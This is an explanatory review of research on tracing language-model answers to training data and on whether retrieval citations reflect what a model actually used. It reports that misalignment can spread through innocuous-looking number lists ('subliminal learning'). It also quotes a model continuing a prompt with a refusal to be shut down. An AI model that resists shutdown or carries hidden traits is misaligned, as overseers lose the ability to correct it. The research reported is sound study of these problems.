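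They found that the remaining error grows with the size of the adjustments and with the number of steps between the document and the end of training. If the same is true of pre-training, which runs for far more steps, the documents a model trained on early would be the hardest to assess. In the lighthouse example, those are the forum posts. Their standard of comparison is also narrower than full retraining, because it measures the effect of leaving an example out of one training step, even if the model trains on that example again later.

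Quirke and colleagues ran the largest of these retraining checks, on a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered most hazardous biology out of its training data. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 130 million tokens, most of them related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to score each token's effect on a biosecurity test. They then retrained it without the top-scoring tenth of the tokens. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, about 21 times the 0.003 increase from removing a random tenth.

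That is strong evidence that the estimates found training text that mattered. But it concerns the model's performance on a whole test. A tenth of the tokens is also 13 million, which is more text than anyone could read beneath a chatbot's answer.

### Checking attributions by unlearning

For pre-training, researchers have mostly had to rely on indirect tests. *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) fully describes the experiment in which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 unlearned documents that had influenced its social reasoning. The researchers used TrackStar to score 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in the training mix against four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and two tests of knowledge, one in the social sciences and one in science and technology.

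The researchers considered the scores of individual documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them within 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. Across these groups, the scores for the social-reasoning test had a correlation of at most 0.22 with those for the other three tests, while those three correlated with each other at 0.76 or more.

The group of documents with the greatest influence on social reasoning combined the topic of literature with the format of customer support. Its score was 16 standard deviations above the average across groups. The same group had a negative influence on the other three tests. Few people would have guessed this category, although its documents contain a lot of dialogue and many uses of "I" and "you".

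The researchers then made the model unlearn the most influential documents within each topic, and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. On the project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), they give the median extra loss of accuracy over 72 such pairs for each test:

| Test | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
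|---|---|---|
| Social reasoning (SocialIQA) | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Science and technology knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social-science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| Scientific reasoning (ARC-Challenge) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The attributions therefore passed only one of the four tests clearly. For scientific reasoning, the documents that TrackStar ranked highest mattered slightly less than random ones. Matlin and colleagues call the validation partial, which seems right. The success on social reasoning is hard to explain by chance or topic alone, but a developer with only the TrackStar scores could not have told which of the four profiles to trust.

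Besides the general limits of unlearning, this experiment had a mismatch between the attribution and its test. The researchers took the gradients for the test questions from the instruction-tuned model but did the unlearning on the model before instruction tuning.

The whole project used about 37,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. It validated the influence of groups of documents for one of the four abilities. According to the project page, unlearning does not identify individual documents as causes. The researchers chose not to release their scores for single documents, and a list of sources beneath an answer would have to rely on such scores.

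## Whether a short list of documents can explain an answer

Even exact measurements of influence would produce a usable list of sources only if a few documents were responsible for the answer. *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) calls the belief that a specific set of training examples accounts for a given behaviour the "data attribution hypothesis". It points out that this belief rests on the unstated assumption that the set is small compared with the full training data.

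A set can be small in that sense and still contain far too many documents to read. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one training document in a million is about 3,200 documents.

Some methods have the assumption built in. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, assume that only a small fraction of the training data has a meaningful influence on any one prediction. Their method simulates how training on each of many overlapping subsets would change the model's answer. It then searches for document scores that minimise this sum:

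½ × squared error in predicting the simulated changes + λ × total size of all the scores

The second term penalises every nonzero score, and λ sets how heavily. STRIDE therefore favours short lists regardless of how many documents mattered, so a short list from it is not evidence for the hypothesis.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects of different training subsets at 0.16 to 0.18, higher than those of any rival method they ran. These low correlations offer little support for the assumption, but they do not refute it, because errors in the simulation could account for much of the shortfall.

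The assumption that a short list of documents can explain an answer is safer when the model has memorised a text. Dagli and colleagues mixed repeated copies of mathematics test problems into a small model's fine-tuning data. The resulting models solved 82 to 90 per cent of the leaked problems. STRIDE combined with a gradient method gave the leaked copy an extreme score for 74 per cent of them, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance.

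Kirchenbauer and colleagues dropped the assumption and measured how densely the training data cluster around a question. When they added copies and paraphrases of 1,000 test questions to a model's fine-tuning data, its accuracy on those questions rose, and density predicted the rise. The results for ordinary pre-training were weaker. A 6.9-billion-parameter model predicted passages slightly better when they had close neighbours in its training data, but density had no significant relation to how well it predicted the wording of the test questions. Both approaches worked best where researchers had planted near-copies of the answer.

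### Ten documents that state the same fact

Facts that many documents repeat are harder to attribute. Suppose, in a smaller version of the lighthouse example, that nine forum posts and one encyclopedia article say Harrow Ness opened in 1887, and that all ten are equally good at teaching a model the date. If n of them are in the training data, let

chance of a correct answer = 1 − (½)ⁿ

One document gives a chance of 0.5, two give 0.75 and ten give 0.999. Removing any one of the ten lowers the chance by about 0.001, but removing all ten lowers it to zero.

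If we measure credit by removing one document at a time, each of the ten documents gets 0.001. Their scores add up to 0.01, so 99 per cent of what the model learned is not attributed to any document. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that the scores are low because removing an example takes away only the information unique to it, while whatever it shares with other examples stays in the data.

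Shapley values do distribute all of the credit. A document's Shapley value is the average gain it brings when the documents are added one by one, in every possible order. Whichever document comes first adds 0.5, the next adds 0.25, and the tenth adds 0.001. Because the documents are interchangeable, each occupies every position equally often and receives a tenth of the total.

However, the shares depend on what counts as one source. If the nine posts are added or removed together as a single forum, the article's share is about 0.25, the average of its gain when it comes first (0.5) and its gain when it comes second (0.001).

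| How credit is assigned | Nine posts together | Encyclopedia article | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one document at a time | 0.009 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Shapley split among ten documents | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.999 |
| Shapley split between two websites | 0.749 | 0.250 | 0.999 |

The article's share rises from 0.10 to 0.25, although the model and its training data are the same. If ten more websites copied the date and the developer trained on them too, the article's share among individual documents would fall to 0.05, even though its text hadn't changed.

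An equal split may be a fair way to pay ten publishers, but it gives a developer no reason to show the encyclopedia article instead of any of the posts. Removing the documents one at a time suggests that none of them mattered. A developer who wants to name one document as "the source" has to choose it on other grounds, such as age or reputation.

Redundancy also distorts influence estimates for real models, although they don't follow this formula. Heo, Yun and colleagues (*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, 2026) point out that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. They corrected the usual sum of individual influences with a term for each pair of examples, which is positive when the two push the model in similar directions. On six combinations of datasets and small models, the corrected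 estimates tracked the effect of retraining without a whole group of examples substantially better than the plain sum did.

In the ten-document example, the individual effects add up to 10/1,024 and the 45 pairs add another 45/1,024, for a total of about 0.054. The true effect of removing all ten documents is 0.999, and combinations of three or more documents account for the difference.

A ranked list can be redundant if near-duplicates all score highly. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that picking the documents with the highest individual scores ignores this kind of interaction between documents. A reader could be shown five copies of one press release and mistake them for five independent sources.

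### A preference learned from lists of numbers

Even a short and correct list can leave a reader none the wiser. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, found an extreme case, which they call subliminal learning: a model picks up a trait from another model's writing although the text has nothing to do with the trait. Their main experiment used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model:

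1. They instructed one copy, the teacher, to love owls and to think about them all the time.
2. They had the teacher continue 30,000 lists of numbers.
3. They discarded any continuation that was not in the required number format, and kept 10,000 of the rest at random.
4. They trained the second copy, the student, on these for ten passes, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

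The model named the owl 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher given no instruction showed no comparable shift, so training on numbers was not enough to cause it.

Misalignment also spread this way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the controls. The researchers had already removed 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from the student's training data.

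Their explanation is that a small training step that gives the teacher a trait also slightly changes everything else it writes, including its numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved that when the student learns to imitate any of this output, a small enough step moves its parameters towards the teacher's. The only exception is a vanishingly rare case where the student's parameter change is at right angles to the teacher's. The proof covers teachers changed by training, not by an instruction, but the owl experiment also worked with trained teachers. The proof also requires teacher and student to start from the same parameters, and in the experiments, traits did not pass reliably between unrelated models.

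A display that correctly attributed the answer "owl" to the number lists would be faithful, because training on those lists produced the preference. But the reader would see only sequences like "285, 574, 384". Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the trait in the filtered data by reading the most frequent outputs, asking a language model to judge them, or putting the examples in a model's prompt to see whether its preference changed.

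It would help the reader to know that a copy of the same model wrote the lists under an instruction to love owls. The lists do not contain that information, so a record of who produced the data would explain more than the documents themselves.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also conclude that the relation between the data and the behaviour would be unclear even after a correct trace. They suspect that the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of the model's parameters. To test this, they added random noise to the parameters of two open models before making the teacher and student copies. Noise should have weakened the link if it depended on meaning, but the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in the other. They acknowledge that this does not prove noise is the cause in ordinary models.

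Subliminal learning may also be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models, mostly fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest with an intermediate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers, up from 8.9 per cent, when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no opening instruction. Nief and colleagues could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning procedure, so they cannot say whether the original result has the same cause.

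How often this happens in commercial models is unknown, although companies routinely train models on text that other models wrote. But one clear case is enough to show that a document can cause an answer without explaining it to anyone who reads the document.

Readable documents can be just as baffling. When Dagli and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", it continued with a refusal to be shut down or silenced. The text that STRIDE ranked as most influential was a legal brief for federal contractors about what to do during a US government shutdown. Perhaps the brief made the phrase more likely, or perhaps STRIDE overrated it because of the word "shutdown". A reader could not tell which, and the brief would not explain the defiant tone in either case.

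### Facts, skills and groups of documents

A defender of attribution can fairly reply that the case of owls and number lists is a poor guide to factual answers like the one about the lighthouse. A reader can compare an answer with a document that states the fact or contains the quotation, but no document states a skill or a disposition in that way. If only one document gives the opening year, there is also no need to divide credit. In the invented example, removal and Shapley values would both assign that document the full 0.5. The reply is weaker for facts that a model could partly guess, since Chang and colleagues found that influential passages often don't state the fact.

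For skills, the defender can attribute the behaviour to a group of documents rather than to single documents, or trace the training of one internal component rather than a whole answer. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did both in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, which studied induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Ness" followed "Harrow" earlier in a passage, an induction head makes "Ness" more likely the next time "Harrow" appears.

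They adapted the influence function to use a measure of how well the head does its job instead of the loss on an answer, and to count only changes to the head's own parameters. They scored all the training text from the period when the heads emerge in four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. Then they repeated that stretch of training, either ignoring the highest-scoring samples, which made up at most a tenth of the total, or adding extra copies of them.

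Leaving out the high-scoring samples made the heads form later or more weakly, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with an equal number of random samples had no such effect, so the attributions passed a proper counterfactual test.

The samples were mostly repetitive: XML files, LaTeX (code for typesetting mathematics), database rows, and junk such as "Aczg" repeated over and over. Any one of them would look like an error in a list of sources, but together they suggest an understandable explanation, that repetitive text teaches a model to copy patterns.

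Chen and colleagues then tested that explanation on text that was not in the models' training data. They had a language model describe the patterns in the 2,000 highest-scoring samples and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding the new text raised the heads' scores by 10 to 16 per cent in all four models. This is stronger evidence than deleting the original samples, because it tests the property the documents share. It also meets Matlin and colleagues' requirement that an explanation should help developers find useful data elsewhere.

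But the influential samples mainly affected how quickly the heads formed. The models eventually reached similar scores whether the researchers removed these samples or added copies of them. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers left out 95 per cent of the samples in the period. Chen and colleagues call the heads' eventual formation a "collective property" of the training data. This is the ten-document problem on a much larger scale, because so much text can teach a model to copy patterns that hardly any of it is necessary. Repetitive text explains why the models learned the skill early, but they would probably have learned it from almost any large body of ordinary writing.

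Induction heads are also a favourable case, because researchers already knew what they do and how to measure it. Chen and colleagues inspected the influential samples for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters but did not retrain those models to check the samples' influence.

Internal components can help even with subliminal learning, where reading the documents doesn't reveal what the model learned from them. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of one model on ten kinds of text written by a teacher model with a favourite animal, including lists of names, solutions to mathematics problems and news summaries. Each kind of text changed the parameters differently, but the teacher's preference should have caused much the same change each time. Their method therefore looks for the change that varies least between kinds of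 text, relative to its average size.

Reversing that change removed the preference, and the model did its tasks as well as before. When they greatly exaggerated the change, the model mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" An investigator could therefore discover the preference without knowing what to look for, which nobody had managed by reading the number lists.

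However, the method always returns some change, and a person has to work out what that change means. Egan and colleagues tested the method on only one 7-billion-parameter model. The method also requires several datasets from the same teacher, so the investigator must already know which texts that teacher wrote.

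## Training models to name the documents they learned from

Influence estimates and searches for matching text both start from a finished model and work back to its training data. A developer could instead train the model to name a source as it answers, so that readers would not need a search or retraining to get one. Models without such training often produce made-up references.

### Identifiers in invented biographies

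In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues tried training TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, to name the documents it learned from. They generated 100,000 short documents about fictional people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams", and no fact appeared in more than one document. They made each document's identifier from the first three letters of each person's surname, as in "bro-goo-aus-joh".

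Their method, source-aware training, has two stages:

1. The model continues its pre-training on the documents, with the identifiers inserted into the text.
2. It then trains on questions, each followed by the answer and the identifier of the document that contains it. These questions cover only half of the documents.

The researchers tested the model on the other half, so it had to cite documents whose identifiers had appeared only in the first stage. They restricted its citations to identifiers that existed.

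When an identifier followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8 per cent of the test questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3 per cent of those. Placing the identifier once, at the beginning or end of a document, mostly failed. Khalifa and colleagues suspect the model then linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to the separate facts in it. An identifier at the end worked reasonably well only if the model first recited the rest of the document.

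They describe the result as "faithful attribution to the pretraining data". This is easier to claim in their test than elsewhere because only one document contained each fact, so any document that supported a correct answer was also the one the model had learned the fact from. There would be no such guarantee for the Harrow Ness date, which has 301 supporting documents.

### Passive and active indexing

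*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved from synthetic biographies to a collection of about 392 million tokens, made up of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and 7,182 invented documents from *RepLiQA* (Monteiro, Noël and colleagues, 2024). Each document is identified by its title. A language model wrote titles for web pages that had no usable one, and renamed duplicates. Titles are much easier for a model to learn than codes. In a preliminary test, a small model picked out the right title for 53.3 per cent of documents, but the right numerical code for only 2.0 per cent.

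The simpler of their two methods, passive indexing, adds the title to the end of each stretch of a document and leaves the model to learn the connection. Active indexing adds practice questions and answers, which language models write from the documents. The questions work in two directions:

- **Source to fact:** the question names a document and asks about something in it. For example, it might ask when the Harrow Ness lighthouse opened according to "Lighthouses of the North Coast".
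- **Fact to source:** the question requires information from two to four related documents but does not mention them. It might ask which of two lighthouses is older. The answer gives both dates, with a title after each.

The practice text totaled 2.75 billion tokens, seven times as many as the original documents. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on a small set of questions with cited answers.

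The program lets a model cite only titles from the collection, so every citation leads to a real document. But the models had already been pre-trained on other text, and if a model learned a fact from a page outside the collection, it can't cite that page.

The restriction could matter a good deal in a commercial system. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that developers could save computation by giving identifiers only to sources they know to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. A model trained this way could name the encyclopedia as its source for 1887, but it could never name the forum, even if it had learned the date there.

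### How often the models cited the right document

Huang and colleagues tested the models on four sets of questions. ASQA contains factual questions that need long answers drawn from several Wikipedia articles, and ELI5 has open-ended questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. SciQAG and RepLiQA contain short questions about single documents. The table gives citation precision, the percentage of citations that were correct, for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. "No indexing" means the model received only the final fine-tuning.

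| Questions | Documents | No indexing | Passive | Active | Gain, active over passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 6.8 |
| ELI5 | Web pages | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 20.4 |
| SciQAG | Scientific papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| RepLiQA | Invented documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 22.0 |

The paper's headline figure, a gain of up to 30.2 percentage points, comes from SciQAG. This is a large improvement on a method that barely worked, but at least two thirds of the citations were still wrong on every task. Among the five models tested, the highest precision on any task was 40.9 per cent, for a 14-billion-parameter model on ASQA.

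Most of the improvement came from the fact-to-source questions. On SciQAG, training with these questions alone reached 30.8 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for the source-to-fact questions alone. More practice text also helped. In an experiment with only the invented documents, precision was still rising when the practice text reached 16 times the length of the originals.

A reader who only wants a correct answer would usually do better with retrieval. A retrieval system answered 62.2 per cent of the RepLiQA questions correctly when it had good search results, compared with 31.9 per cent for the actively indexed model. The retrieval system's score fell to 19.8 per cent when its search results were mostly poor, so training a model to cite from memory could be a useful fallback.

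#### Guessing from the title

A model might choose a title because it sounds right, without having learned where the fact came from. To test this, Huang and colleagues took a model trained only on the invented documents and ranked all 6,822 titles by how close each was in meaning to the question and answer. The correct title came 208th on average. Precision was 55.9 per cent where the correct title was among the closest, and still 40.0 per cent where it was furthest away, at an average rank of 761. The model had evidently learned connections that it could not have guessed from the titles.

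Guessing is a better explanation for correct citations to Wikipedia, where an article's title is usually the name of its subject. In a preliminary test on trivia questions from TriviaQA, a 1-billion-parameter model with no indexing gave the right answer 34.7 per cent of the time but cited the right article 59.6 per cent of the time, so it could often identify the article containing an answer that it could not give.

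### Supporting documents and documents learned from

The four scores in the table measure different things. For ASQA and ELI5, GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, and another model checked whether any passage of the cited document implied each claim. A document that passes this check supports the claim, but the model may have learned the fact from a different document.

Qwen-2.5-7B's original pre-training data probably included many of the Wikipedia facts, either from Wikipedia or from other sites. If the model learned a date from a forum and then cited the Wikipedia article that gives the same date, the citation would be scored as fully correct. The ASQA precision of 30.9 per cent therefore measures how likely a citation is to support its claim, but provides little evidence of where the model learned the claim.

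For SciQAG and RepLiQA, a citation counts as correct only if it names the document that the question came from. This test is stricter, but for scientific papers it still doesn't establish where the model learned the answer, because other papers may report the same result and the model may have been trained on one of them first.

RepLiQA comes closest. Monteiro and colleagues hired writers to invent documents of about a thousand words about people, places and events, with five questions for each document. One document describes a ransomware attack on a fictitious Greenfield University. Language models did badly on the questions when they were not given the documents. If a model trained on the collection can state one of these invented facts, it almost certainly learned it from the document that contains it or from practice text based on that document. FakeWiki's articles are also invented,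 but its scoring accepts any variant of an article that keeps the facts.

Even with invented documents, a matching title does not guarantee that the model learned the answer from the document. Without any of these documents, Qwen-2.5-7B still got 24.2 per cent of the answers right, as graded by GPT-4.1. Some of these were presumably lucky or easy guesses. About a fifth of RepLiQA's questions have no answer in the document, and Huang and colleagues do not mention removing them. If they were kept, a model could get them right by saying that there is no answer, without having learned any fact.

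The stricter standard did not consistently lower scores. With active indexing, models scored 30.9 and 29.3 per cent on the two tasks that required only that the citation support the answer, and 32.6 and 24.4 per cent on the two that required a particular document. The tasks' questions and documents differ too much for these scores to show how often a citation supports an answer but does not name the document it came from. Comparing each score with the same model's score before indexing is more useful. Before indexing, the model already scored 20.0 per cent on ASQA but almost zero on RepLiQA, so the 24.4 per cent on RepLiQA is better evidence that training taught it where facts came from.

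Huang and colleagues also measured the gap more directly, using their best Qwen-2.5-7B model trained on the invented documents. In 7 per cent of examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but was not the one the question was based on. These citations would have counted as correct under the looser standard. The gap is probably much wider for real facts, because invented facts seldom appear in more than one document.

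One of the paper's examples resembles the lighthouse case. Asked when the last game of Copenhagen's basketball season took place in 2023, a model correctly answered 19 May and cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen". The date comes from an invented document called "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". Unless the model guessed the exact day, it learned the date from the invented document but cited Wikipedia.

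Some research in this area looks for the training data that best match an answer, rather than the data the answer came from. *Source Attribution for Large Language Model-Generated Data* (2023) trains a model to write a watermark that identifies a data provider. It defines the source as the provider whose training data correlate most with the generated text, so a model could meet that definition perfectly by naming the closest match.

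### Whether the title is part of how the model answers

A trained model might answer a question with "1887" and correctly name the document it learned the date from. It may have used the same stored information for both the date and the citation, or it may have produced the date in the ordinary way and then used a separately learned skill to match the statement with a title. Citations produced by matching could be accurate for most questions and still fail whenever several documents fit the same answer.

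The second stage of Khalifa and colleagues' training raises the product of two probabilities:

chance of the answer, given the question × chance of the identifier, given the question and the answer

The model writes the answer before the identifier, so the identifier can't affect the answer. The probability the model assigns to each identifier also depends only on the text so far, so it would be the same if a person had typed the answer instead.

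Huang and colleagues ran a version of this test on the invented documents. The model ranked the right title first for 66.4 per cent of questions when they supplied the question and the correct answer, and for 54.2 per cent when it worked from its own answers. So the model could often name the source of an answer it had not given. In their error analysis, 6.2 per cent of examples had the right citation and a wrong answer.

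These results favour the idea of a second skill, but they don't establish it. When someone types in the answer the model would have given, the model's internal computation is also the same, so the title could still draw on whatever produced the date.

The SciQAG results are stronger evidence that citing sources is a separate skill from answering. Active indexing raised citation precision from 0.6 per cent, with no indexing, to 32.6 per cent, while the answer score rose only from 65.9 to 66.6. The model seems to have learned titles for answers that it could mostly give already. Some answers may have improved while others got worse, leaving the average almost unchanged, but the paper's largest gain in citation came on the task where the answers depended least on the indexing.

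Khalifa and colleagues also found that answers and citations respond to different kinds of training. TinyLlama answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly when the documents had no identifiers. Repeating each fact in several documents improved the answers but not the citations, which improved only when the researchers repeated whole documents with their sentences reordered. Replacing the surname codes with random numbers raised the share of correct answers from 88.8 to 95.9 per cent but lowered the share of correct citations from 47.3 to 39.8 per cent.

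There is some evidence on the other side. TinyLlama answered better with identifiers than without them, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that identifiers tie the model more closely to its training data. Active indexing also raised Qwen-2.5-7B's score on RepLiQA from 24.8 per cent with passive indexing to 31.9 per cent. But the practice questions repeat each fact in many wordings, which Huang and colleagues consider the likely reason for the improvement.

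They nevertheless claim that a cited title "simultaneously evidences both data lineage and factual entailment". They reason that active indexing always presents a fact together with the title of its source, so the text that influences the answer also teaches the citation. That would be right if the model had learned the fact from the indexed text. If it already knew the fact, as it apparently did for much of SciQAG, the indexing may have taught it only the title.

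### Retraining without the named document

A counterfactual test could separate these possibilities:

1. Ask the trained model a question, and record its answer and the title it names.
2. Remove the named document, along with all the practice text based on it, and repeat the training with nothing else changed.
3. Ask again, and compare the result with the effect of removing a similar document that the model did not name.

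If the model still gives the same answer after being retrained without the document it named, that document was not necessary for the answer. A variant of this test would change 1887 to 1878 throughout the document and its practice text, retrain the model, and check whether the answer changes to 1878. *Cited but Unused* (2026) makes this kind of substitution in retrieved passages, which requires no retraining.

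The practice text must also be removed, because otherwise the model could learn the fact from that text and the document would look irrelevant. Practice text also makes it harder to say which document a model "learned from". Huang and colleagues print a practice answer that places the television western *Alias Smith and Jones* in the 1950s and cites the Wikipedia article on Jack Arnold, who directed some of its episodes. The series began in 1971. A model that learned this mistake would name the Wikipedia article, although the error probably came from the language model that wrote the practice text.

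The published results include a crude version of the test. Without any of the invented documents, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 24.2 per cent of RepLiQA questions correctly, compared with 31.9 per cent after active indexing. If the model got mostly the same questions right both times, about three quarters of its correct answers after active indexing did not depend on the documents. Some of its correct citations may therefore have accompanied answers it would have given anyway.

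Removing single documents would reveal little about facts that several documents repeat. Researchers could instead plant an invented date in two sources, each with its own title. One model would see the date in three hundred forum posts early in training and in one encyclopedia article near the end. A second model would see the article early and the posts near the end. Researchers would then retrain each model without each source to establish which one had influenced its answer. If the influence switched from the forum to the encyclopedia, a faithful citation should switch too. If both models named the encyclopedia despite that switch, their citations would depend on something other than influence.

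Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report such an experiment, although the compute needed would be manageable at this scale. The longest training run in *Cite Pretrain* took 320 GPU hours, and the invented documents make up only about 2.5% of the collection. Because most facts in the invented documents are unrelated, researchers could leave out several hundred of these documents at once and test all the associated questions after a single run.

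Active indexing would be much harder to apply to a commercial model. At the same ratio of practice text to training text, the 4.6 trillion tokens behind the largest OLMo 2 model would require about 32 trillion tokens of practice text, not counting any retraining to check a citation.

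## Citations to documents the model did not use

To test whether a model learned a date from the training document it cites, an experimenter has to retrain the model without that document. In retrieval-augmented generation, the document is in the prompt, so the experimenter can edit it and ask the question again, which only requires generating one more answer. The model's parameters stay the same, and if the program always picks the most probable next word, the same prompt gives the same answer, so any change comes from the edit.

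Suppose a search finds the encyclopedia article on Harrow Ness, and the model cites it in answering 1887. The experimenter changes the date in the article to 1871 and asks again. If the model now answers 1871, it is following the article. If it still answers 1887 and cites the article, the date came from parametric memory, not from the cited article.

### What a faithful citation requires

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

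1. The cited document is one that the system retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Most evaluations check only the second condition. For the third, the researchers proposed two tests. Altering the relevant information in the document should make the model change its statement or rely on something else. Adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation if the answer stays the same.

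They ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. They copied a short phrase from one of the model's answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again. The pasted phrase adds no information, so it gives the model no good reason to cite the passage.

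The model cited the passage for the phrase in 12 per cent of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57 per cent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 per cent when the model had cited it for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the phrase reappeared in the new answer.

The paper concludes that up to 57 per cent of citations are post-rationalised, but the test shows only how easily a pasted phrase attracts a citation. It doesn't measure how often Command R+ cites unaltered passages it didn't use.

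### Four planted words

*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the prompt.

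They also added a control that the original experiment lacked, measuring how often the model cited the passage without the planted words. For retrieved passages that the answer had not cited, the control rate is zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, the model cited the altered passage at least once in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, but the rate without planting is 100 per cent, so the high rate is not evidence that planting causes citations. Counting only citations for the sentence in question, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

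The main results, which are for passages that were retrieved but not cited, also cover three search agents that other researchers had trained further from the same base model. Reinforcement learning taught these agents to look things up by rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. The table gives the percentage of cited sentences whose citation moved to the passage with the planted words.

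| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Rewarding correct answers did not make the citations more faithful. Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ reliably from the base model, and R-Search was worse on all four question sets, though the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The experiment could have detected a change of about 7 percentage points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. This is unsurprising because the reward does not depend on which passage a sentence cites.

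Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and did not allow searching, which made the comparison somewhat artificial for the agents. Search-R1 declined to answer 42 per cent of the Natural Questions, compared with 30 per cent for the base model, perhaps because Search-R1 would normally have searched again.

The researchers describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. That is a fair description of the altered prompts, but once the words are in the passage, a model told to answer only from the passages might cite it because it is following that instruction literally. The researchers did not check by hand how often this explains the result. A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the first one was unfaithful, because the model may have taken the answer from the passage about Ledger both times.

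The researchers suggest adding the test to training and penalizing the model whenever it cites a passage because of planted words. This would take few resources and might well reduce the problem. But a model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage and still cite passages it had not used.

### Replacing a date in the passages

*Cited but Unused* applies the other test, in which the experimenter alters the relevant information. The researchers gave six open models 800 factual questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and then followed these steps:

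1. They found a number, usually a year, that appeared in both the model's answer and the passages.
2. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles. By default, a year moved by 18 to 40 years.
3. They asked the question again.
4. If the model gave the false value, they classed the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original value, they classed it as coming from parametric memory.

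They left out questions that contained the number. They also discarded the 19 to 24 per cent of cases where the new answer contained neither value.

In one case, the altered passages said that the Seljuk Empire began in 1866. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1037, the correct year, and cited two of the passages. In another, the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, and the model repeated that year with citations that were faithful even though the answer was wrong.

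The table shows how often each model answered from memory and how often it attached a citation to each kind of claim. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Claims from memory | Memory claims with a citation | Passage claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2 | 17 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5 | 44 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3 | 95 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2 | 100 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3 | 89 | 93 |
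| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 94 | 98 |

The four larger models cited passages about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, so readers could infer almost nothing from a citation about where a claim came from. The share of claims from memory rose with size among the Qwen models, though the differences between the three largest are within the margin of error. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama-3.1-8B's share was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

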